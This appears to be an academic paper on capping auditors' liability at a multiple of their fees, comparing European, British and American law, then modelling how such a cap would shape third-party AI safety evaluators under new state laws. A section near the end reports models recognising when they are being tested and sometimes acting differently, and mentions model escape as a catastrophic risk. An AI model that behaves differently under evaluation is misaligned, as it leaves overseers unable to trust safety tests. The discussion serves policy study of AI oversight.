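German law is also narrower about who may sue. In a 2018 case reproduced by Omnilex (2018), the lower court read section 323 as giving claims to the audited company but not to its creditors or shareholders. Ebke (2015) describes how Germany's Federal Court of Justice has nonetheless extended auditors' liability to some third parties by treating the audit contract as protecting them too. He doubts both the legal basis for this extension and its economic effects. For most investors, compensation still depends on the company recovering money, even though its own managers may have organised the fraud.

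Austrian law, as published by JUSLINE, makes auditors liable for intentional or negligent breaches to the company and to affiliated companies that suffer harm. It caps liability for negligence at €2 million in audits of small and medium-sized companies and €4 million in audits of large ones.

### The European recommendation and the British agreements

In 2008, the European Commission recommended that member states limit auditors' liability for the audits of listed companies. It feared that unlimited liability would discourage smaller firms from entering a market that four networks dominated. Member states could set a maximum amount or a formula for calculating it, make each auditor liable only for its own share of the loss, or let companies and auditors agree on a limit. The limit would apply to claims by the company and anyone else with a right to sue, but would not protect an auditor that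 had intentionally breached its duties.

The recommendation was not binding, and it did not produce a common European rule. Germany, Austria and Belgium already had fixed caps. By 2015, Greece based its cap on the auditor's fee, France allowed contracts to limit liability for slight negligence, and Italy had no cap. Kirscht compares member states and finds substantial differences in what auditors owe their clients and even more in what they owe third parties. Most countries treat a third party's claim under tort, the general law of civil wrongs, while in Germany the claim can also be based on contract.

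Britain's Companies Act 2006 generally forbids a company to excuse its auditor from liability for negligence or breach of duty, but since April 2008 it has allowed the two to limit that liability through a "liability limitation agreement". Each agreement covers one financial year, and the company must disclose it and get shareholders' approval. The limit can be a sum of money, a multiple of the fee, a share of the loss or something else. If a court finds the resulting amount lower than is fair and reasonable, it substitutes a fair and reasonable amount. The Act has no separate exception for gross negligence, so this fairness test protects the company from a very low limit.

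An auditor is still liable under these agreements only if it did its work badly. The claim normally belongs to the company, because the House of Lords held in Caparo (1990) that auditors do not generally owe a duty of care to individual investors who rely on the accounts.

Hardly any listed companies have signed such an agreement. Investors saw little reason to give up claims against the auditor, and the SEC's staff considered an auditor with such an agreement not independent under American rules, so British companies with shares listed in New York could not use one. This experience is relevant to the disagreement between Coffee and Partnoy over leaving liability to contract. British companies could choose a limit but mostly kept the legal default. A legal minimum might be equally hard to move away from, as Coffee expected, although the British default was unlimited liability and the pressure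 to change it came from the auditors.

### Why the United States has no cap

American law does not cap auditors' liability, and the SEC's independence rules prevent auditors of public companies from obtaining a cap by contract. If a client promises to protect its auditor from liability for the auditor's own negligence, the SEC no longer treats that auditor as independent. The same rule would be an obstacle to Coffee's suggestion that an auditor might arrange for its client to reimburse it.

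Congress has protected auditors in other ways. The 1995 statute made fraud claims harder to bring, and it generally limits a defendant that did not knowingly break the law to its own share of the damages. Politics after Enron also worked against a cap. Cunningham notes in *Beyond Liability* that many people blamed the scandals on the weaker threat of liability in the 1990s and called for heavier penalties.

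Official bodies later considered a cap without endorsing one. In January 2008, the Government Accountability Office, which carries out studies for Congress, reported that concentration in the audit market did not call for immediate action, and found no general agreement on liability caps or other remedies. That October, the Treasury's Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession could not agree on limiting liability either. In 2006, a private group, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, had suggested that Congress consider a cap in some circumstances, or a safe harbour for auditors that followed defined practices.

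Critics of a cap could point out that the big firms did not publish audited accounts of their own, so outsiders could not easily judge how close any of them was to ruin. The lack of accounts would also make it hard to choose Coffee's multiple, which has to be low enough that the auditor can survive paying the capped amount.

### What the caps leave untested

None of these countries makes an auditor pay simply because its client misled investors. Germany, Austria, Britain and Greece, which has a fee-based cap, all base liability on the auditor's own fault. Australia's law on misleading conduct does not require proof of carelessness, but it still concerns what the auditor itself said. Capped strict liability exists for nuclear plants and oil tankers, but those caps are not based on fees.

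Existing caps therefore show that a legislature can define a fee base, link a cap to insurance and revise the amounts after a scandal. But they don't test the strict liability in Coffee's proposal, so they can't show whether it would make auditors more careful, or how many doubtful clients auditors would refuse if they had to pay for frauds they missed despite careful work.

The exceptions for intent and gross negligence would also work differently under Coffee's rule. If gross negligence removed the cap, investors with large losses would always have a reason to allege it, and the rule would save much less in litigation costs.

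### What caps do to audits

The consultancy London Economics studied auditors' liability for the European Commission in 2006. It found that insurance against very large claims was scarce, that one such claim could bring down a big audit network, and that the risk discouraged mid-sized firms from auditing large companies. Much of the evidence came from surveys and economic modelling, and audit firms had an interest in describing the danger as serious. Arthur Andersen, the obvious precedent for the collapse of a big network, failed after a criminal indictment, which no cap on damages would have prevented.

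Germany has had low caps on auditors' liability for decades, yet the same four networks that dominate elsewhere also dominate the audits of its largest companies. This suggests that liability is not the main obstacle to smaller firms. Large clients also want an auditor with a well-known name and offices in many countries, which a cap does not give smaller firms.

The evidence on audit quality is indirect and mixed. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, used Germany's low auditor liability to isolate the effect of reputation. They studied ComROAD, a German technology company that had invented most of its sales, and its auditor, KPMG. Share prices of KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3 per cent around the events that exposed the fraud, and more clients than usual left KPMG that year. Investors evidently cared about audit quality even where they could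 recover little in court. It is less clear whether their concern was enough to make auditors careful, since KPMG had still missed the fraud.

*Litigation Risk and the Financial Reporting Credibility of Big 4 versus Non-Big 4 Audits* (Khurana and Raman, 2004) compared companies in the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain during the 1990s. Companies audited by one of the biggest firms had a lower cost of equity capital in the United States, but not in the other three countries, where lawsuits were less of a threat. This fits less well with a large role for reputation, because an advantage based mainly on reputation should have appeared in all four countries. However, the countries differ in many other ways, and the study did not compare auditors with and without a cap.

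Changes within one country allow a cleaner comparison. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) examined American companies that went bankrupt before and after the 1995 statute reduced auditors' liability. After the change, auditors were less likely to have warned in their last report that the company might fail. This is consistent with lower liability making auditors less willing to deliver bad news, but it could also reflect changes in the economy or in the kinds of company that went bankrupt.

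In *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, Lennox and Li (2012) studied British audit firms that became limited liability partnerships. This legal form protects the personal wealth of partners who did not work on a failed audit. The study found no evidence that the firms' audits became worse. Reputation and professional discipline may have been enough to maintain quality, or the reform may have changed little because the assets of the firm and the responsible partner remained at risk.

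The evidence on fees agrees better with theory. *Audit Pricing, Legal Liability Regimes, and Big 4 Premiums* (Choi, Kim, Liu and Simunic, 2008) compared 15 countries and found higher audit fees where liability was stricter. A cap should therefore lower fees, but a comparison between whole legal systems cannot show by how much. It also cannot separate savings on insurance and litigation costs from savings on work that auditors no longer do.

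The laboratory test of Schwartz's model comes somewhat closer to Coffee's rule because it involved strict liability. But it did not tie damages to a fee, and its subjects were not running firms that a single award could destroy.

The effect of caps on the supply of auditors is the least certain. IDW's warning about recruitment and the handful of Australian exemptions are suggestive, but neither compares the number of auditors with what it would have been under a different cap. Germany's 2021 reform could provide better evidence because it raised the cap for ordinary negligence much more for listed companies than for most others. Researchers could compare changes in fees, resignations and audit quality between the two groups. However, after Wirecard, Germany also shortened the time an audit partner may serve a client and raised fines for audit firms, so researchers would have to separate the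 effect of the cap from the effects of those changes.

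## What AI evaluators are paid, and what a multiple of it would come to

Coffee could assume that auditors are paid a fee, because public companies must buy audits. AI evaluation is newer and less settled. Some evaluators charge developers, but one of the best known takes no money from them, and the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers will not impose that requirement until 2028. None of the new AI laws adopts Coffee's rule, so the likely size of the liability under it has to be estimated from fees, multiples and harm.

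### An evaluator that charges nothing

METR is a non-profit organisation that studies how capable the most advanced AI systems are and whether their developers can control them. Most of its income comes from donations by foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations that employees of the leading developers make or direct.

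Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR had taken no payment from the leading developers for running evaluations, yet had to compete with them for staff. Donors cover the cost of the evaluations. METR's own account of its funding gives no amounts, but Longterm Wiki, an unofficial source, puts METR's share of one large grant at $17 million.

Four of the biggest developers have worked with METR on these terms. METR's *Why donate?* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants in its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents used inside these companies might escape the companies' control. If METR received no revenue from any of the four, its liability cap for each would be zero, whatever the multiple.

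Strict liability may be the wrong rule for METR anyway, since a published risk assessment is very different from a promise that a system is safe. But the cap would also be zero for an evaluator that made that promise for free, or whose entire fee came from a government.

### The laws that create paying clients

Illinois will create steady demand for outside auditors. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires each "large frontier developer" to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year from 1 January 2028. The term covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement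 in the United States.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act lets the auditor contract for that expertise, so an ordinary accounting firm could take the work. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the audit's result.

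The Act requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test the system itself, and a developer could follow its own framework exactly and still release a dangerous system. The developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the Act does not require it to pay them. Compliance auditors in Illinois may therefore be well paid while the people who test the models continue to work unpaid.

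California passed two laws in September 2026. AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one.

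Under SB 813, a designated organisation may accept payment "at reasonable market rates", and the payment again does not depend on the result. AB 1405 treats "reasonable compensation" as compatible with independence. Both phrases discourage suspiciously high fees but set no minimum. The Illinois Act also permits payment without requiring it. An auditor in either state could apparently work for free, and if a legislature added Coffee's cap to these laws, that auditor's liability would be limited to zero.

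Some developers have promised to use outside evaluators sooner. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An external auditor or evaluator is to check whether each company's controls work as intended. The accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies said these steps could become law "over time" (quoted in IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

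### What a bad auditor would owe

| Measure | Who must use an outside auditor | What the measure does to a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No penalty in its main provisions |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The agency may suspend or end its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
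| White House accord | The six signatories, by their own promise | No legal penalty |

None of these measures makes an auditor pay the victims of a system it wrongly approved. In Illinois, the developer pays the civil penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized for hiring no auditor, but the Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless work. The Act leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so a victim could still sue the auditor for negligence, though a court would first have to decide whether the auditor owed any duty to a stranger.

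Coffee's rule also needs an event that makes the auditor liable. In the securities market, that event is a finding that the client misled investors. The closest equivalent in the Illinois Act is a ban on materially false or misleading statements by a developer about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the developer's own liability depends partly on fault. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Act expressly denies victims a right to sue. Wilson Sonsini found the same express exclusion in New York's RAISE Act but no comparable one in California's frontier AI law, SB 53.

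If the state penalty were the only sum that counted as damages, the cap would rarely matter. With a multiple of ten, an evaluator paid $500,000 would have a $5 million cap, but its client's penalty for a first violation could not exceed $1 million. To give the rule more effect, lawmakers would have to base the payment on what the developer owes its victims under ordinary accident law, or define the harmful event themselves.

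According to Pillsbury, an earlier draft of SB 813 contained a "certification shield" that would have given developers of certified systems a defence against certain civil claims. Coffee's rule ties the gatekeeper's liability to its client's, so under that rule a certificate that protected the developer from a claim would also have protected the evaluator, however poor its testing. The shield would probably have raised evaluators' fees, and therefore the cap on their liability, because developers would have paid more for such a certificate. But a higher cap makes no difference when the developer's defence prevents any payment. Under the enacted version, which drops the shield, a court may consider an audit that followed an identified standard, but the audit does not settle the case.

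### The billion-dollar threshold

The Illinois Act gives a figure for the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. That makes $1 billion a reasonable reference point for all three states.

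The $1 billion figure is a legal threshold, not a forecast. A catastrophe that did $10 billion of damage would meet the same definition. The percentages in the table below would then fall to a tenth of their values, except for the $5 billion cap, which would cover half of the loss. The $1 billion does not include deaths. If a court valued each life at $10 million, 51 deaths would come to $510 million, about half the property threshold.

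The Act also excludes falls in share prices from its measure of property damage. The loss in Coffee's $50 billion example was entirely lost market value, so none of it would count. A developer's investors might lose far more than $1 billion after a scandal without any catastrophe as the Act defines it, and lawmakers would have to decide whether an AI evaluator should be liable to those investors too.

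### What the caps would come to

The fees in this table are hypothetical. If a specialist costs an evaluator $400,000 a year including overheads, $50,000 would pay for one person for about six and a half weeks, $500,000 for five people for three months, and $5 million for a team of twelve or thirteen for a year. The percentages are the share of $1 billion in damages that the evaluator would have to pay.

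| Annual fee from the developer | Multiple of 10 | Multiple of 100 | Multiple of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 (0%) | $0 (0%) | $0 (0%) |
| $50,000 | $500,000 (0.05%) | $5 million (0.5%) | $50 million (5%) |
| $500,000 | $5 million (0.5%) | $50 million (5%) | $500 million (50%) |
| $5 million | $50 million (5%) | $500 million (50%) | $5 billion (100%) |

In the bottom right cell, the evaluator would pay only the $1 billion of damages. With a $500,000 fee and Coffee's illustrative multiple of ten, the victims would recover 0.5 per cent of their damages from the evaluator, slightly less than the 0.65 per cent that Enron's investors would have recovered with the same multiple.

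Covering the full $1 billion would take a multiple of 200 for the $5 million evaluation, 2,000 for the $500,000 one and 20,000 for the cheapest. For ordinary audits, with the average fee of $1.3 million that Partnoy cites, a multiple of about 11 to 19 would have covered the average securities settlement in each year from 2000 to 2002. This compares an average case with an extreme one, so it makes AI evaluation look somewhat worse than it is. For a cyberattack that did $20 million in damage, the $5 million cap would cover a quarter of the loss. But lawmakers are requiring audits largely because of extreme cases.

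If the multiple were very high, evaluators could not pay damages up to the cap, and the judgment-proof problem would return. An evaluator with ten clients that each pay $500,000 a year earns $5 million a year. One client's failure could cost it up to a year's revenue at a multiple of ten, and up to a hundred years' revenue at a multiple of 1,000.

Insurance would solve this only if someone could supply enough of it. For example, a developer might have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm for which it is liable, with an evaluation that costs $500,000 to carry out and a cap of 1,000 times the fee. Each extra dollar of fee then raises the cap by $1,000 and the evaluator's expected payment by $1, until the cap reaches $1 billion. Beyond that point the expected payment stays at $1 million, so the evaluator can break even by charging $1.5 million. A developer with more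 than $500 million of revenue could afford that fee. It would be much harder to find an insurer willing to promise $1 billion based on a guess about a risk with almost no claims history. If the true chance were 1 per cent, the break-even fee would be $10.5 million.

### Payment in kind

Coffee's fee base counts what the auditor receives from its client "directly or indirectly", so it could include benefits other than cash. METR receives "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units of text that developers use to measure and charge for use of their models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* mentions that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had also given METR compute credits and some non-public access earlier.

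Tokens an evaluator spends on testing the developer's own model are like the ledgers a company hands its accountant, because they let the evaluator do the job and leave it with nothing afterwards. But tokens it spends on its other research save it money, so they are much closer to a fee. METR uses its free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, so a court would have to divide them up.

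Someone would also have to put a price on the tokens the developer supplies. If a year's tokens for other research would cost $200,000 at the developer's published prices, but the developer can supply them for $50,000, a multiple of ten gives a cap of either $2 million or $500,000. The published price seems fairer, because the evaluator would otherwise have paid it. Even the larger cap is only 0.2 per cent of the $1 billion threshold.

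Access is harder to value. The Illinois Act requires developers to give their auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so that access should not count as payment. Early access to an unreleased system for the evaluator's own research is a benefit, since it can lead to findings that nobody else can publish. But developers don't sell it on an open market. A legislature could assign it a nominal value of, say, $100,000 a year, but the cap would then depend mostly on an arbitrary number.

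The fee base should exclude foundation grants, because the money does not come from the client. If the $17 million grant counted, a multiple of ten would give METR a cap of $170 million for every developer it assessed, including those that paid it nothing, and a donation-funded organisation could hardly pay that much. Each new donor would also raise the cap, which is close to Huang's objection to basing a penalty on a gatekeeper's total revenue. But a grant should count if a developer gave the foundation the money on the understanding that the evaluator would receive it. That is indirect revenue, and excluding it would let developers pay evaluators without raising the cap.

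Banning evaluators from taking shares in the developer is better than counting those shares as fees when setting the cap. The Illinois Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and AB 1405 prohibits interests that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. An evaluator working outside these laws could still accept shares. If it received $100,000 in shares and the cap were ten times that amount, a tenfold rise in the share price would make its stock worth as much as the cap, $1 million. It is debatable whether a large supply of free tokens is a "financial interest" under the Illinois Act, so an evaluator that depends on them might want an answer before it accepts a paid audit.

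The cap also depends on whether it counts fees for separate work. An evaluator might test a model for free and sell the same developer $2 million of security consulting. Coffee's definition would count the consulting and set the cap at $20 million, ten times that fee. The Australian accountants' scheme counts only the fee for the service that gave rise to the claim. For a claim over the free testing, any multiple of that fee would be zero, and victims could recover only up to whatever minimum cap the law provided.

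## How an AI evaluator would act under such a cap

Liability capped at $5 million would cover almost none of the victims' losses in a $1 billion catastrophe, but it could still be worthwhile if it made evaluators test more carefully. Its effect on testing depends on how much the evaluator stands to lose and how quickly testing reduces the danger. The example below uses invented figures.

### A worked example

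An evaluator charges $500,000 to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. With no testing at all, there is a 5 per cent chance that it clears a system that then causes $1 billion of harm. Each $69,000 of testing halves that chance. If *x* is spending on testing, the chance is

*p(x)* = 5% × exp(−*x* / $100,000)

where exp is the exponential function. Let *L* be the most the evaluator can lose, and assume for now that it always has to pay when a system it cleared causes the catastrophe. The evaluator chooses *x* to make *x* + *p(x)* × *L* as small as possible. One more dollar of testing lowers its expected liability by *p(x)* × *L* / $100,000, so it stops when that saving has fallen to one dollar. This happens at

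*x* = $100,000 × ln(5% × *L* / $100,000)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *L* is below $2 million, even the first dollar of testing saves less than a dollar, and the evaluator does none.

| Most the evaluator can lose | Spending on testing | Chance of clearing a system that causes the harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million or less | $0 | 5% | $50 million |
| $3 million (all its assets) | $41,000 | 3.3% | $33 million |
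| $5 million (10 times the fee) | $92,000 | 2% | $20 million |
| $50 million (100 times the fee) | $322,000 | 0.2% | $2 million |
| $500 million (1,000 times the fee) | $552,000 | 0.02% | $200,000 |
| $1 billion (the full harm) | $621,000 | 0.01% | $100,000 |

If its liability is capped at ten times its fees, the evaluator spends about 15 per cent of what would be best for society on testing. Another $529,000 of testing would reduce expected harm by almost $20 million, or about $38 for every dollar spent, but nearly all of that benefit would go to people other than the evaluator.

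Although the same cap covers only 0.5 per cent of the harm, it induces $92,000 of testing, which cuts expected harm from $50 million to $20 million. That is 60 per cent of the reduction that full liability would achieve, because the early tests find the most. This result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the evaluator had to double its spending each time it wanted to halve the chance of harm, the same cap would induce only about 7 per cent of the ideal spending.

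An evaluator with $3 million of assets and no insurance spends $41,000 on testing under any of these caps, because it would run out of money before its liability reached the cap. An evaluator that charges $50,000 has a cap of $500,000, which is too low to give it a reason to test. One that works for free has a cap of zero, so liability gives it no reason to test either, though it may still test thoroughly because it cares about the result.

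### When the fee no longer covers the cost

In this example, a higher cap makes the evaluator test more, but its expected liability stays at $100,000 whenever it does any testing. Its total cost is $192,000 with a multiple of ten, $422,000 with a multiple of 100 and $652,000 with a multiple of 1,000. The $500,000 fee covers the cost up to a multiple of about 218. Above that, the evaluator has to charge more or refuse the work.

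Charging more raises the cap, which then requires a further fee increase, but here the increases soon become small. With a multiple of 1,000, the evaluator breaks even at a fee of about $683,000. The auditor with a very risky client had no break-even fee because its chance of a claim stayed the same however much it charged, whereas the evaluator can use part of a higher fee to make a claim less likely. A developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue could easily pay the extra $183,000.

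A low multiple creates the opposite problem. Suppose a developer only wants a certificate and looks for the cheapest one. With a multiple of ten, an evaluator could charge $150,000, do no testing and expect to pay $75,000 in damages, 5 per cent of its $1.5 million cap. That would leave it $75,000 before overheads. A rival could profit by charging even less, so competition could push down both the fee and the cap until neither supports any testing.

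If an untested system has a 5 per cent chance of causing the harm, an evaluator that certifies it without testing loses money when the multiple is above 20, because it expects to pay more than its entire fee. With a multiple of 100, an evaluator that can pay the cap needs a fee of at least $399,000, and at that fee it spends $299,000 on testing. To make empty certificates unprofitable, the multiple must exceed one divided by the chance that an untested system causes the harm. If that chance were 0.5 per cent instead of 5, the multiple would have to exceed 200. Coffee's illustrative multiple of ten would be too low in either case, unless developers had other reasons to want a thorough evaluation.

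Higher multiples may leave the riskiest systems without an evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that auditors usually have far less capital than developers, may face liability out of proportion to their fees, and may rationally decline to examine the most dangerous systems. In the example, with a multiple of 100, the evaluator makes a profit on the system that has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe before testing. For a system with a 20 per cent chance, it would need to spend $461,000 on testing and would still expect to pay $100,000 in damages. It would therefore turn down a $500,000 fee, although testing that system would do more good.

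Brundage and colleagues also mention that a developer might sue an evaluator over an honest but critical report that hurt its products or share price, a danger Coffee's cap would not address. Such a suit would make an evaluator less willing to report bad news, counteracting the incentive that liability to victims creates. Brundage and colleagues favour a narrow legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided it does not leave both the developer and the auditor free of liability for the same harm.

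### Investors' losses and physical harm

The evaluator's $5 million covers about as small a share of $1 billion as Coffee's cap would have covered of Enron's losses. Even if that share was acceptable for Enron, it may not be for AI, because physical harm is a different kind of loss from investors' losses.

Suppose a company's false accounts raise its share price from $30 to $50. A person who buys a share from another investor overpays by $20, and the seller gains $20. Velikonja (2015) explains in *Distortion Other Than Price Distortion* that false prices redistribute wealth among shareholders but do not harm them as a class. An investor who holds many companies' shares will sometimes be the seller who gains. Deaths and destroyed property have no such offsetting gains. If, for illustration, three-quarters of Enron's $80 billion had been transfers of this kind, the damage to society would have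 been $20 billion, and the cap would have covered 2.6 per cent of it instead of 0.65 per cent.

Fraud also does real economic damage, so the contrast is not complete. Velikonja notes that a company may hire and invest wastefully to keep up a false story, and that rivals who believe its accounts make bad investments too. On her account, the damages in a securities case could be smaller than the harm to society. Spindler (2016), in *We Have a Consensus on Fraud on the Market—And It's Wrong*, disputes the view that private lawsuits over such frauds serve no purpose, a view that rests partly on the idea that investors' gains and losses even out. So part of Enron's $80 billion was a social loss, though nobody can say exactly how much.

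The victims of an AI catastrophe are also less able to protect themselves than investors are. Investors can pay less for shares in a company with a weak auditor, which gives the company some reason to hire a good one. Someone injured in an attack that an AI system made possible may never have used the system or heard of its evaluator. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) makes a similar point about online platforms, which have little financial reason to protect people outside their network. This argument supports making someone liable to bystanders, but it also counts against a low cap, since bystanders cannot respond to weak incentives by taking their business elsewhere.

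These differences strengthen Partnoy's objection that a multiple of fees reflects the gatekeeper's private costs and gains rather than the cost to society. They also mean that when the cap fails to produce careful testing, more of the resulting loss is a loss to society as a whole, though they do not show that the cap is useless.

### Dangers that tests miss

An auditor that knowingly signs false accounts gains its fees, so a penalty measured in fees is a reasonable deterrent. An AI evaluator could similarly keep quiet about a dangerous result, but a more likely failure may be that its tests are not good enough to reveal the danger.

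Some models can tell when someone is testing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and noticed that the model often said it was under evaluation. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

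In one alignment evaluation of a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported such remarks in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which cites that figure, also discusses an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly. The training reduced covert behaviour in tests but made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

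Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a robot in simulation. Where their reasoning was visible, the models suspected a test in 19 per cent of single exchanges and 6 per cent of longer robot-control episodes. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of this suspicion on outcomes overall, although one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. In one episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" response to a simulated test might be to refuse, but then followed the hazardous instruction.

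When tests become less informative, a capped evaluator can end up spending less on them, even though careful testing would require more. Suppose models' awareness of tests halves what each dollar of testing achieves, so that halving the danger costs $139,000 instead of $69,000. A fully liable evaluator raises its spending from $621,000 to $1.1 million. An evaluator with a $5 million cap cuts its spending from $92,000 to $45,000, because further tests are no longer worth their cost to it. The chance that it clears a system that causes the harm doubles to 4 per cent. With a $4 million cap, it would do no testing.

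Evaluators also lack information they need for better tests. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers. Companies also often updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess them, so an accurate conclusion could become misleading within days or weeks. Under Coffee's rule, lawmakers would have to decide whether the evaluator still pays if the developer changed the system after the test. If it does, the evaluator can avoid liability for those changes only by refusing the client or demanding a right to test every update.

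There may be some dangers that no available test can detect. Suppose such dangers account for one percentage point of the original 5 per cent, and testing reduces only the other four points. A fully liable evaluator would spend $599,000 on testing and still face an expected payment of $10.1 million, almost all of it for dangers it could not have found. It would have to charge about $10.7 million to cover both. With a $5 million cap, the evaluator would spend $69,000 on testing and expect to pay $150,000, so the $500,000 fee would still cover both.

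An evaluator may miss dangers that no existing test could find, which is a strong argument for some cap. As with frauds that no audit could find, full liability would mostly turn the evaluator into an insurer, and many evaluators could not cover losses that large. Liability might encourage research into better tests, but an evaluator that must decide about a system next month can only use the tests that exist.

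Evaluators could also respond to liability by making narrower claims. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit procedure that narrows a safety claim when a model behaves differently under test. An evaluator might report, for example, that a system refused certain requests in conditions it probably recognised as a test. Readers would learn more from this than from a plain pass. Strict liability would encourage such reports if a narrower claim reduced what the evaluator owed. But an evaluator that owed the same amount whenever the developer was liable would gain nothing under the rule by admitting the limits of its tests.

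### Access worth more than the fee

An evaluator may also gain more from pleasing a developer through access to its models than through the fee, and a cap based on fees does not account for this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator cannot test unreleased systems without access to them, whatever anyone would pay for the work.

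Suppose an evaluator finds a serious danger and fears that the developer will drop it for reporting the problem. By keeping quiet, the evaluator would keep one year's fee of $500,000 and access that it values at $2 million. If liability is capped at $5 million, the rule deters the evaluator from keeping quiet only if the chance of having to pay that amount is above 50 per cent. If the access were worth $5 million, the rule would not deter the evaluator even if it were certain to pay.

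AI evaluators have few developers to choose from, so they depend more on each one. An evaluator with five equally large clients gets 20 per cent of its revenue from each. Coffee described a similar problem in auditing in an interview with Multinational Monitor, *Accounting For Bad Accounting*. He said it was once irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that provided less than 1 per cent of its revenue, but the temptation grew when consulting work made some clients much more valuable.

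A legal right to access, like the one in the Illinois Act, would weaken the developer's threat but not remove it, because the developer still chooses its auditor and could switch the following year.

### After a catastrophe

Coffee's rule works only if someone can collect damages. Investors in a failed company can prove their losses from trading records, and lawyers are eager to represent them. But victims of an AI catastrophe might be unable to prove which developer's model helped a terrorist design a pathogen, especially if the terrorist used several. The evaluator is liable only if its client is, so without a finding against a developer, it would owe nothing.

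A lower chance of payment has the same effect as a lower cap. If the evaluator in the example expects to pay in only half the cases where it should, its $5 million cap has the effect of a $2.5 million cap, and it spends $22,000 on testing instead of $92,000. If the chance is below 40 per cent, it does no testing.

Courts would almost certainly still be working after a $1 billion disaster, so the main obstacle to holding an evaluator liable would be tracing the cause. In a much larger catastrophe, courts might not be able to function, many victims might have no surviving relatives to claim for them, and the evaluator itself might no longer exist. Raising the multiple would not help, because the evaluator would not expect to pay the larger sum either. The evaluator's employees have their own reasons to fear such a catastrophe, but they bear only a tiny share of the danger.

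### Reputation, licences and the developer's own liability

The example so far counts only damages. An evaluator that cleared a system before a catastrophe would probably also lose clients, and a regulator might take away its licence. Brundage and colleagues recommend an oversight body for AI auditors that could revoke their accreditation. This threat can deter even an evaluator with no savings, because it puts future income at risk.

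Suppose an evaluator has ten clients that each pay $500,000 a year, and a fifth of that revenue is profit. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, ten years of profit are worth $6.7 million today, more than the $5 million cap. If a missed catastrophe would end its business, the evaluator would spend about $121,000 on testing even with no liability. Adding liability up to the cap raises this to $177,000 and reduces expected harm from about $15 million to $8.5 million. Capped liability is therefore a useful incentive here, but not the main one. A non-profit evaluator has no profits to protect, though it may be just as worried about losing its donors' trust.

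An evaluator's reputation is less at risk when any evaluator could have made the same mistake. If every available test would have missed the danger, clients and regulators may reasonably decide that nobody else would have done better. The evaluator would still have to pay under strict liability.

The developer is also liable, and it usually has far more money. A developer that expected to pay the full $1 billion would benefit from $621,000 of testing, so it would have good reason to hire an evaluator that did it properly instead of looking for the cheapest certificate. The race to lower fees would then be much less of a concern. On this view, the evaluator's liability supplements the developer's and need not cover the whole harm.

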